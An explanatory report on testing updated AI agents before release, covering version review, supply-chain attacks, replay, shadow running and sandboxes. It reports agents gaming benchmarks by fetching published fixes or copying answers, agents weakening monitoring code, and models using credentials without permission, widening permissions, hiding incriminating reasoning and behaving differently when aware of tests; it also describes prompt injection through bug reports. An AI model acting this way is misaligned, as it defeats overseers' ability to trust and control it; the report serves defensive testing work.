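# Supervised live testing of updated AI agent software

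## What is a supervised live test of changed agent software?

A supervised live test is a trial in which a new version of an AI agent does real work on real systems, within set limits, while a programmer watches and can stop it. The test takes place before the new version takes over the old one's work. Software teams have long released ordinary programs gradually, but agents need more care than most programs because they choose their own actions, and the effects of some of those actions last after the test ends.

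An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running commands or editing files, and carries them out through tools. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe a loop of perception, reasoning and action that runs until the agent reaches its goal. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot run anything by itself. The ordinary code around it, called the harness, builds the model's prompts, runs the tools, keeps the memory and enforces permissions. To repair a failing test, for example, the model might first write a request to run the test. The harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may then request a file, then an edit, then another test run. The full sequence of steps in a task is called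 a trajectory.

### The parts of a version

A version is one exact combination of model, prompts, harness, tools, permissions and dependencies (outside software that the agent's code relies on). Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, similarly write that the baseline maintainers need to recover when a change fails can include prompts, runtime images (packaged copies of the environment the agent runs in), tools, permissions and approval policies. Much of the research literature counts prompts and tools as part of the harness. A reviewer does better to keep the three separate, because a programmer can change one without changing the others, and each kind of change has altered what an agent does or delivers in recorded cases.

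In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested the effect of changing the model by having three coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. Each agent made 52 runs on one model and 52 on a larger model from the same family, with its software and the task unchanged. The larger model produced better predictions on average, but the gain was more than twice as large with one agent as with the other two. On flights from a later year, that difference between agents was no longer clear. A model can also change without notice, because the company that hosts it can alter the build behind an unchanged name. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) therefore advises operators to fix the model's identifier and log it with every decision.

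A single sentence in the prompt can matter as much. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a user kept pressing agents to raise their score on a file that also contained the right answers. In 403 runs, agents exploited the file, mostly by copying the answers or training on them. Explicitly telling agents not to use the answers mostly stopped this.

The harness case is cleaner because *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only how the harness managed the model's working memory as it filled. The altered harness shortened older tool results and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, the agent completely solved 72 with the altered harness, up from 43. Lewis deliberately made the working memory small,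 so the gain may be smaller for models with more memory available.

Changes to tools can change an agent's behavior without changing its results. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 tasks, twice each, with the same model throughout. One release rewrote the search tools and reworked how tool output reached the model. The agent still solved 26% of the tasks, but its tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6 per task, and it consumed 52% more text. All of these changes passed the project's automated checks.

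The clearest example involves permissions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first gave their agents web access during a bug-fixing benchmark. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. As for dependencies, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that two harnesses gave agents a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the one the grading software used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component under its own copy and the grader then crashed.

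A change to the software may not affect results. Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. The OpenCode harness trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 percentage points with one model, but led one of them by 14 points with another model on other tasks. Results from someone else's agent are therefore a poor guide to one's own, and a difference between two versions means little without a repeat run of the old version for comparison.

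### An invented example: the bug-report agent

In a fictitious example, a software company has an agent that reads bug reports, edits code, runs tests and opens pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague must accept before they enter the shared code. Version 1 has been in use for some months when the team prepares version 2, which has a new model, new access to a shell (a tool for sending arbitrary commands to the operating system) and one updated dependency.

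| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Older model | New model |
| Prompts | The team's instructions | Unchanged |
| Harness | The team's own code | Unchanged |
| Tools | Read reports, edit files, run the test suite, open pull requests | The same, plus a shell |
| Permissions | What those four tools allow | Also whatever the shell's account may do |
| Dependencies | Library that fetches bug reports, old release | Same library, new release |

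If version 2 behaves oddly, the team will not know which change caused it. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends changing one variable at a time, for instance by validating a new model with the existing prompts before changing the prompts. The team could follow that advice by trying the new model with the old tools and adding the shell later, though this would take more rounds of testing.

### Why an agent is harder to test than an ordinary program

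Programmers expect an ordinary test to give the same result each time it runs on the same code, but an agent's results can vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found that the share solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. The variation persisted at temperature zero, a setting that in theory removes chance from the model's choice of words. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small differences grew into different strategies. One agent solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and only 16% in all five. A single success by version 2 on a given bug is therefore weak evidence that it will fix the same bug again. For this reason, *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents after a change,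 allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail.

Actions also have lasting effects. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that hostile text may trick a chat system into giving a misleading answer, but can lead an agent to run unauthorised code or leak data. They add that a minor error early in a trajectory can cascade into high-impact actions. If version 2 deletes a branch of the code or posts a customer's details in a public pull request, going back to version 1 (a rollback) restores the old software but does not undo the damage.

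Version 2's range of actions is also open-ended. Version 1 had four tools, and a tester could go through what each might do. Version 2 has a shell, so it can compose commands that nobody on the team has thought of, and only the permissions of the account and the surrounding system limit what those commands can reach. Conventional tests miss much of this even in milder cases. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that unit and integration tests, which check pieces of code and their connections, cannot catch the regressions they measured, because these arose from the interaction between harness and model.

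### Three risks of an update

The most common worry is that an ordinary mistake makes the agent worse. The new model might misread bug reports, or get tests to pass by weakening them. If such faults show up at all, it is in a comparison with the old version's measured behaviour, the baseline. Their cause can also be hard to identify. According to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, users who notice a decline after a harness update typically blame the model.

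An update can also give the agent more authority than anyone intended. Suppose the account that runs version 2's shell is allowed to write directly to the shared code. The agent no longer needs a pull request, so its work skips the review a colleague used to do, although nobody decided to remove that step. Zhang and colleagues list excessive tool privileges as one route to misuse in applications built on language models. Performance scores are poor at detecting this fault because extra authority often helps an agent finish its tasks. The agents that fetched published fixes from GitHub, for example, would have scored well. A written comparison of the two versions' powers helps reviewers find the fault. Ge and colleagues describe a tool, AgentRiskBOM, that records each version's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies so that a reviewer can see what changed. They note that this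 record informs a decision but does not enforce it.

An update can also deliver malicious code even when the agent itself works perfectly. Zhang and colleagues list compromised update channels and model repositories among the threats, but their classification does not include the rate of such attacks. In the example, hostile code in the new library release would run as part of the harness, with the harness's credentials and without any choice by the model, so a programmer who watched only the agent's chosen actions would see nothing unusual. Confirming that the package is the one its publisher released is not enough either. Ge and colleagues note that Cerebrum, a system for distributing agents, has integrity checks to establish which package a user received but no formal process for vetting what uploaded agents do. Malicious code can act as soon as it runs, so a live test comes too late to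 be the main defence against it.

### The order of work

The process starts with review, moves to replay or shadow running and then a limited live test, and ends with wider release and an audit of the logs. Published procedures broadly follow this order but differ in detail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) has seven stages, including a sandbox (an environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the agent can reach), shadow running and a controlled activation. A procedure by Ponduru, summarised in a survey by Ge and colleagues, recommends an independent review between the first limited release and the wide one, but nobody has yet evaluated how well the procedure works. The same survey reports operational evidence from the bank Nubank, whose framework combines checks before release with gradual rollout and has been used in five customer support deployments.

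The order also depends on the new version not starting without permission. Ben Sghaier and colleagues observe that most command-line coding agents either update themselves or press users to upgrade. The supervising programmer, who has the authority and the means to stop the test, therefore begins by turning off automatic updates.

**Review.** The programmer compares the versions in all six parts, including those the team calls unchanged. For the bug-report agent, the programmer asks why it needs a shell, which account the shell uses and who published the new library release. *Governed Capability Evolution* requires a new version's register entry to list its origin, interface changes, permissions, dependencies and estimated risk. The programmer can reject the version at this point or send it back to be split into smaller changes.

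In a **replay**, the new version works through recorded past tasks. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a form in which the agent receives the recorded tool results, so nothing touches a live system. **Shadow running** uses current tasks and records the actions the agent proposes instead of carrying them out. The programmer chooses the tasks, writes down beforehand what counts as good enough, and compares the outcomes with the baseline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says the old version must remain runnable for this comparison, because dependencies and outside services change over time. If the old version now fails tasks it used to pass, it is no longer a reliable baseline, and the release should wait until someone finds the cause.

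**Limited live test.** Version 2 now receives a few real bug reports. The programmer has set limits in advance on which repositories and tools the agent can use, how many tool calls it can make, how long it can run and how much it can spend, and watches what it does on the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires an explicit stopping condition and an explicit authority to stop. It also cautions that shadow running or approval of individual actions may be more suitable than unrestricted live execution for an agent that can modify records or trigger outside processes. The bug-report agent is this kind of agent, so the programmer might begin by approving each shell command by hand.

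**Wider release.** If the test meets its criteria, the programmer sends a larger share of bug reports to version 2. Teams often do this through a canary release, in which they give the new version a small share of real work and compare it with the old one before giving it more. The programmer now compares the two versions over many trajectories instead of following single ones. Version 1 stays installed and ready so that the programmer can order a rollback if version 2 falls short.

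**Log audit.** After the test, the programmer, or preferably a colleague who did not run it, uses the stored record to reconstruct what version 2 did and looks for actions that nobody noticed at the time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests keeping a digital fingerprint of both versions, the start and end times, the amount of work the new version handled, its measurements, any alerts, the reason for any rollback and the steps taken to repair its effects. The first audit should come right after the limited test, before anyone decides whether to widen it. If the auditor finds a shell command outside the bug-report agent's repositories, the version goes back to review, even if its pull requests were good.

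## What should be reviewed before the new version runs?

The review starts with what the agent can access and ends with the code that logs its actions. Access comes first because tight limits on it reduce the damage from faults that the reviewer misses elsewhere, and controlled studies show that reviewers miss many faults.

### Tools, permissions, credentials and network access

What an agent can do with a tool depends on the account that runs it, the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that the account can read, and the network connections it can open, so a list of tools is not enough. The reviewer records all of these for both versions. In the example, suppose the harness opens pull requests with an access token that any program running under its account can read.

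| | Version 1 | Version 2 as proposed | Version 2 after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Four fixed tools | The same, plus a shell | The same, plus a shell |
| Account | The harness's account | The shell shares the harness's account | The shell and the test suite run under a separate, restricted account |
| Credentials | The harness uses the token to open pull requests | Any shell command can read the token | The restricted account cannot read the token |
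| Network | Bug tracker and code host | Whatever the server can reach | No connections from the restricted account |

The token is the same in both versions, so a reviewer who compared only the permission settings would find no difference. But a shell command could use the token for anything the code host allows, including direct writes to the shared code. The reviewer therefore moves the shell to an account that cannot read the token. The team also sets the code host to refuse direct writes with that token, which protects the shared code even if the harness has a fault. The test suite also runs under the restricted account now, because an agent that can edit and run tests can execute any code it writes, a weakness nobody had noticed in version 1.

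The reviewer also asks who can write text that the agent will read. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes what went wrong at Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent to sort incoming reports on GitHub and gave it a shell. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and a report could contain instructions that the agent might follow. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since removed the agent and plans to give any future automation read-only access and no shell. Version 2 would also have a shell and read reports from strangers, so the reviewer restricts the live test to reports written by employees.

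### Prompts and model

The reviewer needs the full text the model receives, including anything the harness adds, because the file the team edits may be only part of it. The reviewer also checks the model's exact identifier and settings, and any other models the agent passes work to. Some Claude Code users complained that it handed tasks to a cheaper model more often than they expected and that they could see this only in the detailed logs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

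Reading an update confirms what changed, but it is a poor way to predict what a new sentence or setting will do. The best-documented example is the coding agent Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, traces weeks of complaints to three changes to the software around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence but greatly reduced delays on most tasks. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called the wrong tradeoff.

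On March 26, Anthropic released a change to the harness that cleared the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The code should have done this once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the stored copies that reduce the computation needed for repeated requests.

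The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, alongside its new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. In a later investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic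 withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems, although an outside audit of Claude Code session files described similar symptoms. InfoQ attributes the failure to reproduce them partly to staff using different builds than the public did.

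Anthropic also reran its automated reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the reasoning bug. With access to all the repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a newer model can catch faults its predecessor missed, but the test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about. The postmortem does not report how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on sound changes.

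Anthropic promised several remedies:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build.
- Its automated reviewer will receive additional repositories as context, and customers will get the improved version.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and Anthropic will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and changes intended for one model will apply only to that model.
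- Any change that might make the agent less capable will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

Anthropic adjusts its harness before each model release because each model behaves slightly differently, so the bug-report team should not assume that its old instructions suit version 2's new model. The reviewer cannot tell whether they do just by reading them, so the reviewer lists conditions that need testing, such as long tasks and sessions resumed after a break, and checks that the planned tests include them.

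### Dependencies, version pinning and signed releases

The library that fetches bug reports needs a different kind of check, because an attacker may have tampered with the new release. On February 17, 2026, an unauthorised party published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Rizwan reports that the Cline program inside was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release, so a reviewer who compared only the agent's code would have found nothing. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added line that installed another program, OpenClaw, whenever someone installed Cline.

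According to *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), security researcher Adnan Khan was the first to report the release. Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the stolen publishing token by 11:23 a.m., about eight hours after the release appeared. OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the harm was low, but the line that installed it could have installed any other program.

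The attack was also avoidable. Khan had privately reported the weakness in Cline's report-sorting agent on January 1, but Cline acted only when he made it public on February 9. Its staff then deleted the wrong token, and a management page showed no active tokens although the exposed one still worked. Cline now checks that each old credential no longer works. The bug-report team should do the same if it replaces version 1's token.

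**Version pinning** means recording the exact release of each dependency, usually with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). The installer then fetches that release and rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. A team that had pinned Cline to the previous release would not have received 2.3.0. Pins must also cover whatever a dependency itself installs. The line in Cline 2.3.0 installed the latest version of OpenClaw, so people who installed Cline 2.3.0 on different days could have received different code.

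A team that pins a version still has to decide when a new release is safe to adopt. A simple precaution is to wait so that others have time to find problems. Waiting a day would have avoided the Cline release. Checking a public database might not have, because OSV's entry, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), is dated two days after the release. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team might wait less when a release fixes a known vulnerability.

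A **signed release** carries a cryptographic signature, which lets the user check that the holder of a particular key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and automated build produced a package. The security company StepSecurity noted that legitimate Cline releases carried such attestations and that version 2.3.0 had none. An installer that refused packages without an attestation would have blocked version 2.3.0. Cline now publishes to npm only through the automated process that creates attestations, and it no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens.

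Signatures would have been less useful against the attack on Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the project's repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The code contained instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's system and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented it from running. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to July 13, 2025, and the release to July 17. Amazon discovered the breach on July 23, after security researchers flagged it. A valid attestation would have traced the malicious release to Amazon's own repository, so someone still has to read what changed.

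For version 2, the reviewer downloads both releases of the library and compares every file, including the scripts that run at installation. The reviewer then checks the new release's attestation, pins the release by hash and builds the agent on a machine that has no credentials. Since the release fixes nothing urgent, the team waits a week before using it, which would have been just long enough to avoid the compromised Amazon Q release.

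### Logging, alerts and the tests that guard them

An agent may write part of its own next version or of the system that monitors it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened monitoring in code they were changing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The reviewer should therefore treat logs, alerts and monitors as a separate item on the list, even when the stated purpose of a change is unrelated to them.

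The reviewer lists every log, alert and monitor in the old version and checks the new version's code for each one, rather than relying on a summary of the change, especially one written by an agent. Any removal or exception needs approval from a named person. The reviewer then triggers each alert in a safe test environment and confirms that someone receives it. The agent's account should not have write access to the monitoring code or its settings.

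Tests need the same attention. Suppose a test runs a forbidden command and checks that an alert arrives. If one change deletes both the alert and this test, the remaining tests still pass. The reviewer therefore compares test names and contents between the two versions and looks for tests that someone has disabled or made easier to pass.

Logging can also become inadequate without any change to its code. Version 1's harness records which of the four tools the agent used and on which file. When the agent uses the shell, the same code would record only that it did so, which is nearly useless to anyone investigating a deleted branch. The reviewer asks the team to record each full command, its output and whether it succeeded, and to remove passwords and tokens before storing the record.

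### How many faults do reviewers find?

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 participants, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java without telling them the study was about security. Eighty participants, chosen at random, received code open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. The other 66 received code that accepted negative numbers where it should not. In the first group, 52 participants (65%) found the vulnerability, compared with 14 (21%) in the second. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what type, and 20 more found it. The remaining 60 participants (41% of the total) never did.

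*Less is More* (2022) describes a similar experiment on the effect of instructions, in which 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java with two planted vulnerabilities. Of the 33 who received no instructions about security, one noticed that the code could write users' passwords to an error log, and seven noticed an obsolete method for protecting stored passwords. Of the 117 whom the researchers told to look for security problems, about 46% found the logging fault and 62% found the obsolete method. Some of these 117 also had a checklist, either one with 22 items or a shorter one with only the relevant items, but the checklists made no clear difference. About 46% found the logging fault whether they had the long checklist, the short one, or none.

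The participants were online volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and many people who opened the studies did not finish. Reviewers who know the system might do better, or they might do worse if they have many other changes to review. Neither experiment tested changes to an agent's prompts or permissions. Still, the instructions had a large enough effect to be worth copying. A colleague asked "Can a shell command read the access token?" about version 2 is more likely to find the problem than one asked for a general review.

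Developers who work with AI-written code also do not reliably look for such problems unless prompted. In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. The others either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities. The sample is small, but the uninstructed group in *Less is More* had a similar result.

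### Can AI reviewers make up for a shortage of human ones?

Reviewers are also short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer using AI. By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

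Over the study period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to receive approval without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss some defects and incidents. The company also gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so other firms may see smaller effects.

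Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, where AI-written pull requests usually received human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that extra review work can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

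Current AI reviewers catch only some of the errors that tests miss. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. At high effort, Opus 5.5 still accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, accepted 78% at low effort. The reviewers made the opposite mistake much less often, rejecting correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all models and settings.

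The 45% figure may overstate the problem because, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers also work at Trust My Bot, which makes an agent harness that uses this kind of review.

AI reviewers have also missed many faults in tests on other material. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on 40 pull requests that had introduced real vulnerabilities at Airbnb. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 57% of them after the researchers had tuned its instructions, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested somewhat older models on 174 pull requests with known defects. The best systems found about a third. The commercial reviewer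 Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments counted as useful, so a team that judged it by how useful its comments were could badly overestimate how many defects it catches. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what enters the shared code.

Review works better when the fault is self-contained and the reviewer has a specific question. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to find vulnerabilities in their own code identified 70 of 89 proven cases. But all 89 samples were vulnerable, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the detection rate for planted bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much unstated knowledge of the subject was needed to find the bug. For one function, all five AI reviews questioned a different assumption and declared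 the code correct.

This limitation matters for version 2 because the team's rule that every change must go through a pull request may not appear in the code. An AI reviewer can check that the shell obeys the rule only if someone tells the reviewer about it. The team should therefore supply its written limits along with the code, much as Anthropic plans to supply more repositories.

An AI review is cheap enough to run on every change. The Opus reviews in the experiment by Shen and colleagues averaged about nine cents each. An AI reviewer's objections are worth checking, but its approval is weak evidence that a change is sound. If time is short, the programmer can leave routine code to the AI reviewer and the tests, and personally read the account settings for the shell, the library's installation scripts, and every change to monitoring.

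## How can the new version be tried without acting on real systems?

Review misses some faults, so the programmer next runs version 2 where its actions cannot reach customers, colleagues or the shared code. The programmer can replay past tasks, run version 2 in shadow mode alongside version 1 on current tasks, or let it act on copies of the real systems inside a sandbox. Replay is a sensible first step because the logs already contain the tasks and version 1's results.

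### Replay and its central difficulty

The programmer draws a random sample of past bug reports from the logs to see how often version 2 is likely to fail in ordinary use, which a tougher sample of only the hardest reports would not show. Version 2 receives each report as version 1 received it and chooses an action. If version 1 took the same action, the harness returns the recorded result and version 2 continues. At the end, the programmer compares the two trajectories. The programmer should also run version 1 through the same replay several times to measure its ordinary variation.

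Replay becomes difficult once version 2 does something that version 1 did not. Suppose version 1 opened one file and ran the tests, but version 2 uses its shell to search the whole repository for an error message. The log has no result for that search. If the harness returns the closest recorded result, version 2 continues with false information. If the harness returns an error, version 2 may try workarounds it would never need on a working system. In either case, the rest of the trajectory is poor evidence of how version 2 would behave in real use. Because version 2 has a new shell, it is likely to depart from the log within the first few steps.

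A short replay avoids much of this. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI cut off real ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers finalised their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at how the released model had behaved.

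OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same. One forecast, for a habit of using the browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

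A coding agent is harder to simulate because one response can include hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues point out that nobody can fully rebuild the outside systems as they were, while letting an untested model act on live ones could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. They therefore had a second language model, a tool simulator, write the results of the tool calls. It had four aids:

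- the original trajectory, so that identical calls could get identical results;
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands that did not need the network;
- a searchable store of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model was shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, which is close to chance. The simulated results looked plausible, but a plausible test result can still be wrong. A more useful check was to run the old model, GPT-5.4, in the simulator, where it misbehaved at rates close to those in its real work. The bug-report team can do the same with version 1. If version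 1 behaves differently in replay than in its logs, the team should fix the replay before judging version 2.

### OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work

OpenAI has used this method to compare new models with old ones on its employees' tasks in Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, according to its system card, the safety report released with the model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the highest rate in the simulation's chart was 0.00251, or about one task in 400, and OpenAI said that "the absolute number remains low".

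OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparison that used GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline. OpenAI selected past tasks whose conversation and files it could recover, kept everything up to the final turn, and had each model complete that turn with simulated tools. A monitor then rated the severity of the result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received a flag at that level.

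| Result on the same 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Trajectories with reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The gap in serious flags is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, each of the 107 flags would be equally likely to come from either, and a split at least as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur about once in 5,000 trials. The size of the improvement is less certain, since the counts are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Both calculations treat the flags as independent, so the evidence would be weaker if many came from a few similar projects.

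A small team could not detect a difference like this. At the same rates, 1,000 replayed tasks would produce one or two serious flags for Sol and probably one or none for Astra. The bug-report team can use replay to compare common faults and to find trajectories worth reading, but a clean result would not rule out rare, serious faults. Even OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

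A flag means that the monitor classified a simulated trajectory as misaligned. It does not prove that the model meant harm, and a person still has to check the case because monitors raise false alarms. Some flags clearly deserve attention, such as the card's examples of Astra using a service's credential without the user's permission and giving a scheduled agent broader permissions than the job required.

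The absence of a flag is harder to interpret because the monitor judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This probably matters less for the most destructive actions, because a monitor can recognise many of them without the reasoning.

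Astra also showed awareness of being tested more often, and a model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that test awareness doesn't fully explain the difference, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

The totals also obscure a regression in Astra, which drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. A team about to give its agent a shell should compare replay results by type of fault, because that category should matter more to it than the total. OpenAI regards the simulation as a guide to risk inside the company and cautions against using it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

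### Shadow running

Recorded tasks also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Shadow running avoids this problem by using current tasks.

When a bug report arrives, the team sends it to both versions. Version 1 does the work as usual. The harness running version 2 records each action the model requests in a separate log instead of carrying it out. The programmer then checks the log for actions outside version 2's limits, such as a command that would write directly to the shared code. The harness or the tools must block the actions, because a prompt telling the model to only propose them would work only if the model obeyed.

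Version 2 can't continue past its first proposed action without seeing the result. The programmer can instead have it follow version 1, so that at every step version 2 sees the real history of version 1's work and proposes the next action. Each proposal responds to a real situation, but the programmer never learns where version 2's own choices would have led. The method can show that version 2 has started proposing risky commands, but not whether it would have fixed the bug.

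Another option is to run only version 2's read-only actions, so that it can choose its own steps until it tries to change something. Reading can still do harm, though. In the flagged example, Astra used the credential to read private messages, and a request to a website can leak confidential data. The programmer should therefore allow specific reads, such as opening files in the test copy of the repository, and refuse the rest.

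Shadow running blocks only the actions that the model chooses, so any malicious code in the new library release would still run. The new version therefore needs a sandbox even when none of its proposed actions are carried out.

### Sandboxed trials

In a sandboxed trial, version 2 carries out its actions on copies or stand-ins instead of the real systems. The team gives it a copy of the repository, a stand-in for the bug tracker and a stand-in for the code host that accepts pull requests without sending them anywhere. Versions 1 and 2 then work through the same set of reports in separate, identical sandboxes. The programmer compares the changed files, the test results, the processes each version started and the connections it attempted. The team then deletes the sandboxes so that nothing left over from one trial affects the next.

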